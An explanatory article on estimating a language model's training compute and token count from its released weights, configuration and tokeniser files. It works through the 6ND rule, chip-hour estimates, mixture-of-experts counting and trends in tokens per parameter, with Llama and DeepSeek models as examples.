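# Estimating a Model's Training Compute and Token Count from Its Released Weights

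## What are training compute and token counts, and how are they calculated?

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a machine-learning model. Researchers use it to compare models because models trained with more compute tend to perform better. The EU AI Act also uses it, attaching a legal presumption to models trained with more than 10^25 operations. For a large language model, training compute depends mainly on the model's size and the amount of text it processed in training. Many developers let anyone download the finished model but keep the training text, the training programs and the records of the run private. Outsiders can then measure the model's size, but they have to infer the amount of text or find it stated elsewhere.

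### Basic terms

A language model is a mathematical function that takes text and returns a probability for every possible next token. A token is a whole word, a fragment of a word or a punctuation mark. A program called a tokeniser splits text into tokens, and different tokenisers split it differently. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the Llama 3 tokeniser averages 3.94 characters of English per token, compared with 3.17 for Llama 2's. At those rates, a trillion characters would be about 254 billion tokens with the Llama 3 tokeniser and 315 billion with the Llama 2 tokeniser, so token counts from different model families are only roughly comparable.

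The function contains many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and their values after training are the model's weights. The number of parameters is usually written N. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024 and which is the worked example below, has 405 billion parameters.

Training shows the model text and adjusts its parameters slightly to raise the probability it gives to the token that comes next. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, averaged over many tokens and measured in nats. A lower loss means better predictions. A loss of 2 nats means that the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the correct tokens was about 13.5%.

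D is the number of training tokens, including repeats. An epoch is one full pass over the dataset, so training for four epochs on one trillion unique tokens gives a D of four trillion.

Developers divide training into two phases. In pretraining, by far the longer phase for a model like Llama 3.1, the model learns to predict the next token across a huge collection of text. In post-training, it learns to follow instructions and improves at particular skills such as coding. Published token counts often cover only pretraining, as Meta's do.

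Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. Chips usually perform a multiplication and an addition together as one instruction. *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, counts that pair as two FLOP, as chip makers' data sheets do, and warns that some measuring tools count it as one. Mixing the two conventions makes an estimate wrong by a factor of two.

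### Counting the operations: C ≈ 6ND

The standard estimate of a language model's training compute, C, is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) derive it in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* from the operations one layer of the network performs on one token.

Most of a language model consists of matrices. A layer with an n × m matrix of parameters turns a list of n numbers into a list of m numbers. It multiplies each parameter by one input and adds the product to a running sum, so a forward pass of one list through the layer takes 2 FLOP per parameter.

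To learn, the computer must then work backwards from the error. At each layer it makes two calculations. It works out how the loss would change with each parameter of the layer, which it needs for adjusting them, and how the loss would change with each of the layer's inputs, which it hands to the layer before. Each is a matrix multiplication as large as the forward one, so the backward pass costs 4 FLOP per parameter. Summed over all layers and all tokens:

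C ≈ 2ND (forward) + 4ND (backward) = 6ND

A model that merely generates text performs no backward pass and costs about 2N per token.

Marius Hobbhahn and Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI checked the 2:1 ratio of backward to forward computation, first by calculation and then with a profiler, a tool that records the operations a program runs. They found ratios between 1:1 and 3:1 in small or unusual networks, and close to 2:1 in deep networks that process many examples at once. The first layer's ratio is 1:1 because it has no earlier layer to pass an error to, but this has little effect in a model with 126 layers, such as Llama 3.1 405B. Updating the parameters with Adam, a common method, takes about 18 FLOP per parameter, but this happens only once per batch. Meta's batches grew to 16 million tokens, and the forward and backward passes over a batch of that size take nearly 100 million FLOP per parameter.

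A more serious omission is part of attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the ones before it. This part multiplies tokens' representations with each other and involves no parameters, so 6N doesn't count it. It grows with the length of text the model handles at once. Kaplan and colleagues left it out because it is small when the text is short relative to the width of the network. NVIDIA's *Llama 3.1 405B 25.02 (DGXC Benchmarking)*, a set of speed tests, includes it. For passages of 8,192 tokens, NVIDIA calculates 2.65 trillion FLOP per token, 9% more than the 2.43 trillion that 6N gives.

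The gap is wider for small models. For Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama and 15 trillion tokens, *UberWeb* (2026) uses 6ND and gets 7.2×10^23 FLOP, while *Scaling with Collapse* (2025) lists 9.46×10^23, about 30% more for the same model and token count. NVIDIA's formula gives about 8.7×10^23 for a model with these dimensions, so attention and the other terms that 6ND omits could account for roughly two thirds of the difference.

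A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only some of its sub-networks, so N in the formula has to be the number of active parameters, the ones used to process a given token. A model with a very large file may take far less compute to train than its total parameter count suggests.

For Llama 3.1 405B, which is not a mixture of experts, Meta gives 15.6 trillion pretraining tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

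Meta reports the same figure, but it does not cover all of the training. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes a further stage of about 800 billion tokens that extended the model's context, the length of text it can handle at once, from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. The wording suggests that these tokens were in addition to the 15.6 trillion. If so, the stage adds 2×10^24 operations by the 6ND rule, and up to 2.6×10^24 more for attention, which at the full length takes more compute per token than all the parameters together. Six rounds of post-training followed. These stages don't change the order of magnitude here, but a compute figure is hard to interpret without knowing which stages it includes. In its database of models, Epoch AI counts the compute for pretraining and for any pretrained model used as a component, and records fine-tuning compute in a separate column.

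### Counting the chip time

The other method starts from the hardware and needs neither N nor D:

C ≈ number of chips × seconds × peak FLOP per second × utilisation

Developers often combine the first two factors into GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one graphics processor in use for one hour. The manufacturer's data sheet lists the peak speed, and utilisation is the share of that peak that the training run achieves.

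Chips run well below their peak speed because data arrives from memory more slowly than the processor can use it, and because thousands of chips have to exchange results over a network at every step. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for the group's database, gives a typical utilisation of 30–50% of peak speed for large training runs. One of its worked examples is ImageGPT, a 2020 image model whose published account mentioned roughly 2,500 days on NVIDIA's V100 chip. At a peak of 125 trillion FLOP per second and an assumed utilisation of 30%, that makes 8.1×10^21 FLOP.

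A chip's peak speed depends on the number format, since chips work faster with less precise numbers. NVIDIA's benchmark notes list the H100, the chip Meta used, at 989 trillion FLOP per second in the 16-bit format BF16 and 1,979 trillion in the 8-bit format FP8. However, NVIDIA's H100 product page lists 1,979 trillion for BF16, with an asterisk. Epoch AI explains that on the data sheet for the preceding chip, the asterisk marks speeds that assume sparsity, a shortcut for matrices with many zeros that isn't used in ordinary training. Using the H100 figure with the asterisk doubles the compute estimate.

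For Llama 3.1 405B the model card from Meta, the short data sheet that accompanies the weights, gives 30.84 million H100-hours. On 16,384 chips, the largest number that Meta used at once, that would take about 78 days. At full speed the chips would have performed

30.84 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 989 × 10^12 FLOP per second ≈ 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP

Dividing the 3.8×10^25 from the 6ND rule by this number gives an average utilisation of about 35%.

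That is a little lower than the 38–43% that Meta's team measured. The measured figures cover the time the chips were training, and training often stopped. The team counted 466 interruptions in one 54-day period, most of them hardware faults, and reports only that useful training filled more than 90% of the elapsed time. Utilisation of 41% for 90% of the time averages 37%. The rest of the gap may come from what the hours include, since it is unclear from the card whether they cover the long-context stage or post-training. The choice of formula also matters, as NVIDIA's fuller count of operations gives 38% for the same hours.

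An outsider who had only the GPU-hours would have to guess the utilisation. Epoch AI's typical range of 30–50% gives 3.3×10^25 to 5.5×10^25 FLOP for this model. NVIDIA's tests reached 54% on up to 2,304 chips, but those runs lasted 50 steps, too short to include the failures that interrupt a run of several months. Because utilisation has to be guessed, Epoch AI prefers to count operations wherever the token count is known, though an estimate that guesses only the utilisation still falls within Epoch AI's narrowest error band.

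The two methods can also disagree because some developers save memory by discarding intermediate results during the forward pass and recalculating them during the backward pass. The chips then do up to a third more work than 6ND accounts for. Meta avoided this for its 8,192-token passages, which makes Llama 3.1 405B a better example than most for comparing the two methods.

### What developers publish

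How much of this an outsider can calculate depends on what the developer released with the weights. A weights-only release includes the weights and a description of the architecture. From these an outsider can determine N, including the active parameters of a mixture-of-experts model, but no other input to either rule.

Many developers add a technical report or a model card, but they decide what it contains, and outsiders have to take the numbers on trust. The Llama 3.1 report gives the total number of training tokens, 15.6 trillion, which is the only figure about the data that the 6ND rule requires. It also gives rough proportions (half general knowledge, a quarter mathematics and reasoning, the rest code and languages other than English), but it names no datasets that anyone could count. The European Open Source AI Index, which grades models on their openness, is therefore slightly harsh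 in judging that the report discloses nothing about the training data. The Index also notes that Meta's code repository offers only the code for running the model.

A full release, such as the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models, also includes the training data, code, logs and checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during the run). Outsiders can then calculate D by multiplying the number of tokens in each batch by the number of steps in the log, and compare the result with the dataset. If the log records how long each step took, they can calculate utilisation too.

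| Input | Weights only | Weights and report: Llama 3.1 405B | Full release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | Countable | 405 billion | Countable |
| Training tokens (D) | Missing | 15.6 trillion, as stated | Batch size × steps, from the logs |
| Unique tokens | Missing | Not stated separately | Countable in the data |
| Chips | Missing | Up to 16,384 H100s, as stated | From the logs or documentation |
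| GPU-hours | Missing | 30.84 million, as stated | From the logs |
| Utilisation | Missing | 38–43%, as stated | From step times and chip type |

Few models come with as much detail as this one. In *Hugging Carbon*, Wang, Ming and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate the emissions from training 5,227 models, each with more than 5,000 downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. They first needed each model's training compute, so they sorted the models into three tiers by how much information was disclosed about them. Models in the top tier came with enough information for a cross-check like the one above. For the middle tier, they filled the gaps using patterns from the top tier. For the bottom tier, which had little or no usable disclosure, they used rough assumptions.

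A weights-only release gives the parameter count N, but calculating the training compute C also requires the token count D. *UberWeb*'s table includes three models with 8 billion parameters whose training compute differs by up to 36-fold because they were trained on different numbers of tokens. DatologyAI trained one on 1 trillion tokens, Meta trained another on 15 trillion, and the Chinese company Alibaba trained Qwen3-8B on 36 trillion. By the 6ND rule, their training compute was 4.8×10^22, 7.2×10^23 and 1.7×10^24 FLOP, respectively.

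## What can be read directly from the published files?

A released model usually consists of one or more weights files, a configuration file that lists the model's dimensions, and tokeniser files. Anyone can use the weights and configuration to count the parameters exactly and estimate how much compute each training token took. The tokeniser files give some evidence about the kinds of text the developer used, but not about the amount.

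### Counting the parameters of Llama 3 8B

Many developers publish weights in the Safetensors format. Its specification on docs.rs requires a header that lists every tensor (an array of numbers, such as a matrix) with its name, number format, shape and position in the file. Hugging Face's *Metadata Parsing* explains how to download the header alone. For BLOOM, an open model from 2022, a reader can get the parameter count of 176 billion from the headers without downloading the 352 gigabytes of weights.

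The same count can be done by hand from the configuration file. For Meta's Llama 3 8B, a copy of this file on Hugging Face lists a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, a width of 4,096, 32 layers and a feed-forward width of 14,336. The width is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token inside the model. An input embedding, a table with one row per vocabulary entry, supplies the first such list. Each layer then applies attention, followed by a feed-forward network that processes each token separately. Finally, an output matrix turns the list into a score for every possible next token.

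Attention uses separate matrices for queries, keys and values, and a fourth that combines the results. The model compares a token's query with the keys of earlier tokens to calculate how much of each value to take in. It does this in 32 parallel "heads", each 128 numbers wide, but the heads share eight sets of keys and values, so the key and value matrices each have only 8 × 128 = 1,024 columns.

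| Part of the model | Shape | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Input embedding | 128,256 × 4,096 | 525,336,576 |
| Query and output matrices, per layer | 2 × (4,096 × 4,096) | 33,554,432 |
| Key and value matrices, per layer | 2 × (4,096 × 1,024) | 8,388,608 |
| Feed-forward matrices, per layer | 3 × (4,096 × 14,336) | 176,160,768 |
| Normalisation, per layer | 2 × 4,096 | 8,192 |
| All 32 layers | 32 × 218,112,000 | 6,979,584,000 |
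| Final normalisation | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| Output matrix | 4,096 × 128,256 | 525,336,576 |
| **Total** | | **8,030,261,248** |

A parameter count taken from the header can be too high, because some files also store numbers that training never changes. Hugging Face lists 137.0 million parameters for the smallest GPT-2, but the model has 124.4 million. The other 12.6 million are entries in the fixed masks that stop tokens from attending to later ones.

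For a model with 8.03 billion parameters, the 6ND rule gives about 4.8×10^10 FLOP of training compute per token, or 4.8×10^22 per trillion tokens. The tensor shapes can't be used to determine the total, because they are the same after one trillion tokens as after fifteen trillion. The parameter count still allows a rough plausibility check. A model of this size would need about 208 trillion pretraining tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP, several times more than any token count mentioned so far.

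### Parameters that cost more or less than 6 FLOP per token

The input embedding takes almost no compute, because the computer looks up one row instead of multiplying by the whole table. Epoch AI counts it as zero. Leaving it out lowers the estimate for Llama 3 8B to 4.5×10^10 FLOP per token. In the 405B model, the table makes up only 0.5% of the parameters, so omitting it barely changes the estimate. In models that use a single matrix for both input and output, nothing needs to be subtracted, because the output step multiplies by the whole matrix.

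The 6ND estimate leaves out the compute used for attention. For Llama 3 8B and passages of 8,192 tokens, Epoch AI's formula gives another 1.3×10^10 FLOP per token in training, which brings the total to 5.8×10^10. At 131,072 tokens, attention alone would take 2.1×10^11 FLOP per token, more than four times the amount 6ND counts. The formula assumes that the software compares each token with every other token in the passage. Software that skips later tokens, which the model has to ignore anyway, does about half as much attention computation.

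The configuration file gives the maximum length, 8,192 tokens for this model, but not the number of tokens trained at each length. The formula for attention cost also doesn't work for newer designs. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model whose attention layers select at most 512 entries from the earlier text, plus a window of the latest 128 tokens. An outsider has to derive the attention cost of such a model from its architecture.

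DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash is also a mixture-of-experts model, so most of its parameters are idle for any given token. Each of its 40 layers has 385 sub-networks, called experts. One of them processes every token, and the model chooses six more for each token. An expert has three matrices of 5,120 × 2,304, or 35.4 million parameters:

All experts: 40 × 385 × 35.4 million ≈ 545 billion

Experts in use: 40 × 7 × 35.4 million ≈ 9.9 billion

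Including attention and the other shared parts, the model has 552 billion parameters, of which 16 billion are active for each token. The tensor shapes show how many experts the model has, but the number used per token is a setting that an outsider has to get from the configuration file or the technical report.

DeepSeek also gives a lower active parameter count of 8 billion for reading a prompt, when the model can skip most of the work of its upper 20 layers. In training, the model must predict every token, which uses all 40 layers, so 16 billion is the right count for the 6ND rule. With the 45 trillion tokens that DeepSeek reports, the rule gives 4.3×10^24 FLOP. Using all 552 billion parameters would give 1.5×10^26 FLOP, which is 35 times too high and would wrongly put the model far above the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

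Extra modules complicate the count further. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has another 196 billion parameters in lookup tables for short sequences of tokens. These are about a quarter of the release's parameters, but each token uses only 48 rows of 256 numbers from them, so they add very little compute. The model also has a vision encoder, which turns images into input for the language model. DeepSeek first trained the encoder separately on about 47 billion pairs of images and texts, then kept it mostly frozen (unchanged) for the first 28 trillion tokens of the main run. After pretraining, DeepSeek froze the main model and trained a third module, which drafts several tokens ahead to speed up generation. A frozen main model that only supplies inputs to another module needs no backward pass, so it takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter per token instead of 6. The weights contain no record of which parts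 the developer froze, or for how long.

The number format of the file may differ from the format used in training. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report on the previous generation, describes how DeepSeek adapted the expert weights to a 4-bit format during post-training. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026), a study of running the smaller model of that generation on older chips, lists 4-bit numbers for the chosen experts and mostly 8-bit numbers for the rest. Estimating the parameter count from the file size at two bytes per parameter, as in Llama 3 8B, would therefore give a number that is far too low. Some files also pack two 4-bit weights into one 8-bit entry, so a count based on the header can be too low as well.

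The published format also doesn't reliably indicate which peak speed to use in the chip-time method. Epoch AI counts operations the same way whatever the format, but DeepSeek counts an 8-bit operation as half of a 16-bit one, and a 4-bit operation as a quarter, when it compares the compute needed to run its models. The FLOP figures from those comparisons are therefore not interchangeable with 6ND estimates.

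### What the tokeniser adds

Most developers build their tokenisers with byte-pair encoding. This algorithm starts from single bytes, finds the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often in a body of text, merges that pair into a new token, and repeats this until the vocabulary is full. The published files usually list the merges in the order the algorithm made them.

Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixture Inference*, used this order to work out what the text consisted of. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the pair "t" and "h" occurs 30 times per thousand bytes of English and 10 times per thousand bytes of Python code, while a pair of spaces occurs 5 times in English and 40 times in Python. If the algorithm merged the spaces first, they must have been more frequent in the mixture as a whole. With a as the share of English, this means

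5a + 40(1 − a) ≥ 30a + 10(1 − a), so a ≤ 55%

Every merge gives such an inequality for each pair that the algorithm could have merged instead. Hayase and colleagues counted the pairs in sample texts from each category and used a program to find the shares that best fit the inequalities. The samples are not the original text, so some inequalities always conflict, and the program minimises the total violation.

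To test the method, they trained 100 tokenisers for each type of mixture, each on 10 gigabytes of text mixed in random proportions. They then estimated those proportions from the merge lists. The table shows their results converted to typical errors in percentage points.

| Mixture | Typical error |
|---|---|
| 5 natural languages | 0.02 |
| 5 programming languages | 0.06 |
| 5 domains: web, books, Wikipedia, academic papers and code | 1.3 |
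| 10 natural languages | 0.015 |
| 10 natural languages, with samples from a different source | 1.7 |
| 10 natural languages, tokeniser built from characters instead of bytes | 0.9 |

Random guesses are typically off by 20 points with five categories and 12 points with ten, so the method works well even in its worst case here. The most relevant result for real models is probably the one where the tokenisers were trained on web text and the samples came from Wikipedia, because an outsider seldom has samples that match a developer's private data.

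Even when accurate, these estimates give only proportions, not the amount of text. Each inequality compares two counts, so repeating the whole body of text a thousand times would leave them all unchanged. Hayase and colleagues note one possible clue to size. When two pairs are equally frequent, SentencePiece, a common program for building tokenisers, merges the shorter one first, which leaves a recognisable pattern in the list of merges. Exact ties become rarer as the text grows, so the pattern might indicate how much text there was. They left this for future work, and it would measure only the text used for the tokeniser.

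The text used to train a tokeniser often differs from the model's training data. Land and Bartolo (2024) point out in *Fishing for Magikarp* that developers typically build the tokeniser separately and on a smaller dataset. For Llama 3, Hayase and colleagues found that Meta kept the 100,000 merges of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 tokeniser and added 27,744 of its own. They estimated that the text behind the new merges was 48.5% non-English and 30.2% code, whereas the model's training data was about 8% multilingual text and 17% code, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*. Meta added the new tokens mainly to handle other languages better, so the text behind them was a poor sample of the training data. The model's data mixture also changed during training, as Meta raised the share of non-English text and added more mathematics.

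When a tokeniser and a model are trained on different data, the weights can contain evidence of the mismatch. Land and Bartolo searched for tokens that had hardly occurred in a model's training data. They took the 2% of tokens whose embeddings most suggested this and prompted the model to repeat each one. For GPT-NeoX, whose developers used the same dataset for the tokeniser and the model, 10 of 993 candidates were given a probability below 1%. OLMo has the same tokeniser but different training data, and its count was 178 of 993. For Llama 3 8B it was 556 of 2,540. An outsider who finds many such tokens has reason not to assume that the model's training data had the same proportions as the tokeniser's.

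The vocabulary can also help show whether the tokeniser was trained on a particular dataset, as Tong and colleagues first demonstrated in *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025). Common strings become tokens whatever the dataset, so rare tokens are more informative. In *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales*, Jain, Upman and Gowda (2026) measure how much of a candidate dataset is encoded as rare tokens, and compare the result with those from tokenisers they trained without that dataset. Evidence that the tokeniser was trained on a dataset would still not show how much of it went into the model's training, or how often the developer repeated it.

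Developers could also withhold some of this evidence. *Train It and Forget It* (2025) argues that a tokeniser can work without its merge list. But Hayase and colleagues point out that the list can be rebuilt from the vocabulary if the tokens are numbered in order of creation, so a developer who wanted to hide the list would also have to shuffle the numbering.

### What the files leave out

The files needed to run a model contain neither the number of training steps nor the batch sizes. Even with a known step count, an estimate of the token count could be wrong if the batch size changed during training. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B with batches of 4 million tokens at first, 8 million after the first 252 million tokens, and 16 million after 2.87 trillion. At those batch sizes, training on 15.6 trillion tokens took about 1.15 million steps. Multiplying those steps by the final batch size would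 overstate the token count by 18%.

The files also do not record the number of passes over the data. Training for fifteen epochs on one trillion tokens produces files of the same size and layout as training for one epoch on fifteen trillion. Researchers have searched the weight values for statistical signs of long training and of descent from another model, but neither can be looked up directly.

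The published file also leaves out restarts and abandoned work. When a run goes wrong, the developer may return to an earlier checkpoint and continue with different settings. The discarded branch used compute, but the file contains only the branch the developer kept. Averaging models hides more of the work, because the average has the same shape as each model that went into it and the file doesn't show how many there were. Meta averaged several checkpoints from the end of pretraining, and in post-training it averaged models from experiments with different data or settings.

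The Safetensors header has an optional free-text field where a developer could record the token count, but in Hugging Face's examples it contains only the name of the software framework. Token counts usually appear in the model card instead. For Llama 3 8B, Meta reports more than 15 trillion tokens and 1.3 million GPU-hours. By the 6ND rule, these figures imply a utilisation of only about 16%, roughly half the low end of Epoch AI's typical range. The run may have been inefficient, or the hours may include other work, and there is no way to tell which from the weights.

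Two further kinds of file would help. The first is the optimiser state, the data that the training program needs to resume a run. For Adam, it normally includes a step counter and two running averages for every parameter. The counter gives the number of updates since the developer last reset it, but converting that into tokens requires the batch sizes. The averages are little help in estimating the length of the run because they cover only recent steps. With the settings that DeepSeek used for the parts of V4.1-Flash trained with Adam, a step's contribution to the slower average halves about every 14 steps. Developers usually leave out the optimiser state because it isn't needed to run the model and can be larger than the weights.

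Some developers also publish a series of intermediate checkpoints, commonly labeled with the step or token number. These labels give a minimum length for the run and, if the batch size is known, an estimate of the token count D. Outsiders can measure the loss of each checkpoint to see whether it falls as the labels suggest. However, the labels are still the developer's own statements, and a series that includes only the successful branch omits abandoned work, just as the final file does.

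## Why does the parameter count no longer indicate the number of training tokens?

The published files give the parameter count N but not the token count D, so outsiders would like to calculate D from N. For a few years this was roughly possible for the largest language models, because developers followed published research on how many tokens to train a model of a given size on. They have since stopped following it, mainly because smaller models trained on more tokens are cheaper to run. Among dense models (those that use all their parameters for every token) released since 2024, the number of training tokens per parameter ranges from about 26 to more than 23,000.

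### The compute-optimal ratio

By the 6ND rule, a developer with a fixed amount of compute can train a large model on few tokens or a smaller model on more. The compute-optimal split is the one that gives the lowest loss.

Kaplan and colleagues concluded in 2020 that most additional compute should go into larger models. In their fit, the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the best number of tokens as C^0.27, where C is compute. With ten times the compute, the best model is therefore 5.4 times larger but is trained on only 1.9 times as many tokens. Many developers acted on this. OpenAI's GPT-3 (175 billion parameters), AI21's Jurassic-1 (178 billion) and DeepMind's Gopher (280 billion) were each trained on 300 billion tokens, between one and two per parameter. In 2021, an outsider could have guessed 300 billion tokens for almost any very large model without knowing its size.

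Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) contradicted this advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters. In one of their three analyses, they trained models of different sizes at each of nine compute budgets and looked for the size with the lowest loss. All three analyses indicated that parameters and tokens should grow about equally, so ten times the compute calls for roughly three times as many parameters and three times as many tokens. The first analysis estimated the optimum at 20.2 billion tokens for a model with 1 billion parameters and 205 billion tokens for one with 10 billion. The rule of 20 tokens per parameter comes from these estimates.

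To test the result, they trained a model called Chinchilla on 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same compute as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters (70 billion). Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and Gopher scored 60.0%.

Hoffmann and colleagues trace part of their disagreement with Kaplan's team to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually over a run, which reduces the loss. Kaplan's team used the same schedule for every model, so the losses they measured partway through a run were higher than the model would have reached in a shorter run with a schedule set to that length. This made short runs of small models look less effective than they were. Most of the models Kaplan's team trained were also much smaller than those in the later study.

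The figure of 20 tokens per parameter was always approximate. The third analysis gives an optimum of 40 billion parameters for Gopher's compute, which implies 2.4 trillion tokens, or 60 per parameter. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues found in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024) that models trained on 10, 40 or 80 tokens per parameter also came close to the best loss for their compute, and they suggested that the optimum may be a range.

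For a short time, the rule still gave outsiders a usable estimate. In Epoch AI's table of open-weight models, four large models from 2023 have roughly 20 training tokens per parameter: Falcon-180B (19), LLaMA-65B (22), Falcon-40B (25) and Llama 2 70B (29). Multiplying their parameter counts by 20 gives estimates within about 30% of the actual token counts. But Meta trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on the same 2 trillion tokens as the 70-billion-parameter one, so the estimate for the smaller model is too low by a factor of 14.

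### Why developers train small models for longer

The compute-optimal ratio accounts only for training compute. A model with N parameters also uses about 2N FLOP for each token it reads or generates after training, so a smaller model saves compute each time someone uses it. Training on more tokens per parameter than this ratio is called overtraining, although it is usually deliberate.

Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, added the cost of use to the calculation:

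Lifetime compute = 6 × N × training tokens + 2 × N × tokens served

They then used a loss-prediction formula from Hoffmann's team to find the combination of N and D that reaches a given loss with the least lifetime compute. In one example, a developer wants the quality of a compute-optimal 13-billion-parameter model and expects to serve 2 trillion tokens. The formula predicts that a 7-billion-parameter model can reach the same loss with about 1.24 trillion training tokens.

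| | 13 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 577 billion | 1.24 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | 44 | 177 |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 4.5×10^22 | 5.2×10^22 |
| Compute for 2 trillion served tokens (FLOP) | 5.2×10^22 | 2.8×10^22 |
| Lifetime compute (FLOP) | 9.7×10^22 | 8.0×10^22 |

The larger model has 44 tokens per parameter rather than 20 because the formula comes from Hoffmann's third analysis. Training the smaller model takes 16% more compute, but serving it takes 12 billion fewer FLOP per token. The savings equal the extra training compute after about 590 billion served tokens, and after 2 trillion, the smaller model has used 17% less compute in total.

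Developers have a stronger reason to train small models when they minimize cost in money rather than FLOP. Sardana and colleagues assume that chips reach 50% of their peak speed in training but only 1% when generating text, because a model produces its output one token at a time. For a developer who expects 17.5 billion requests and wants the quality of a compute-optimal 30-billion-parameter model, they calculate that the cheapest choice is an 8.6-billion-parameter model trained on 12.1 trillion tokens, or about 1,400 tokens per parameter. This cuts the total cost by 58%, although the training compute more than doubles, from 2.8×10^23 to 6.2×10^23 FLOP.

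In this account, the best token count depends on how much use the developer expects, which an outsider can't read from the weights. It also depends on how people will use the model. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, considered models that make several attempts at each problem and need only one correct answer. A small model can make more attempts with the same compute. The researchers compared models trained with 2.56×10^19 FLOP, giving each the same compute for answering. On LAMBADA, which tests predicting the last word of a passage, a model with 37 million parameters succeeded in 49.9% of cases, compared with 27.3% for the best model near the Chinchilla ratio, which had 455 million. By the 6ND rule, the small model was trained on about 3,100 tokens per parameter and the larger one on about 21. All the models in this study had fewer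 than a billion parameters, and the measure assumes that someone can recognise the correct answer among the attempts.

### The ratios in released models

| Model | Year | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Chinchilla | 2022 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
| Llama 2 70B | 2023 | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 29 |
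| Llama 2 7B | 2023 | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 286 |
| Nemotron-4 340B | 2024 | 340 billion | 9 trillion | 26 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 39 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2024 | 32.5 billion | 18 trillion | 554 |
| EXAONE 3.5 32B | 2024 | 32 billion | 6.5 trillion | 203 |
| EXAONE 4.0 32B | 2025 | 32 billion | 14 trillion | 438 |
| Qwen3-8B | 2025 | 8 billion | 36 trillion | 4,500 |
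| LFM-2.5-1.2B | 2026 | 1.2 billion | 28 trillion | 23,000 |

LG released the two EXAONE models seven months apart. They have the same number of parameters, but the later one had more than twice as many training tokens and twice the compute.

At 8 billion parameters the spread is wider. The rule of 20 tokens per parameter gives 160 billion tokens and 7.7×10^21 FLOP. DatologyAI's model was trained on 1 trillion tokens, Meta's on 15 trillion and Alibaba's on 36 trillion, so the rule's token estimate is too low by factors of 6, 94 and 225.

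Smaller models can have even more training tokens per parameter. *UberWeb* lists 28 trillion tokens and 1.9×10^23 FLOP for Liquid AI's LFM-2.5-1.2B. If Alibaba's smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, was trained on the same 36 trillion tokens as the 8-billion-parameter version, it had 60,000 tokens per parameter but took only 1.3×10^23 FLOP to train.

Venkat Somala and Yafah Edelman of Epoch AI found in August 2025 that the ratio of training tokens to parameters in open-weight models had grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022, and that recent models had a ratio about 20 times Chinchilla's. A published number can be either this ratio or a multiple of the recommended ratio, and the two can be confused. For example, an appendix by Roberts and colleagues says Llama 2 7B was trained at about 290 times the recommended ratio, but 290 is its number of tokens per parameter, about 14 times the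 recommendation.

The release date and the model's family are now better clues to D than its size. Most of the dense models from April 2024 to July 2025 in Epoch AI's table were trained on between 6.5 and 18 trillion tokens, a threefold range, while their ratios of tokens to parameters varied by a factor of 21. Developers also often use one dataset for a whole family, as Meta did for Llama 2, so an outsider who knows one model's token count can use it as a first estimate for the others. That estimate may be wrong, because Alibaba, for example, describes the dataset for its Qwen2.5 family as "up to 18 trillion tokens", and some of those models may have been trained on fewer.

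For very large dense models, the old ratio still gives a rough minimum. Every dense model above 40 billion parameters from 2023 onwards for which Epoch AI lists a token count was trained on at least 19 tokens per parameter. At 20 tokens per parameter, training compute is 120N², which reaches the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP at about 290 billion parameters. A recent dense model larger than that therefore probably exceeds the threshold. This is an inference from usual practice, and a developer could train a large model on fewer tokens.

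### Mixture-of-experts models have two ratios

For a mixture-of-experts model, the ratio of training tokens to parameters depends on whether one counts total or active parameters. Epoch AI's trend uses active parameters. The *synthetic pretraining tracker*, a website that lists the token counts of open-weight models, divides by total parameters.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per total parameter | Tokens per active parameter |
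|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBRX | 132 billion | 36 billion | 12 trillion | 91 | 333 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 22 | 400 |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 15.5 | 484 |
| Trinity Large | 400 billion | 13 billion | 17 trillion | 43 | 1,300 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 552 billion | 16 billion | 45 trillion | 82 | 2,800 |

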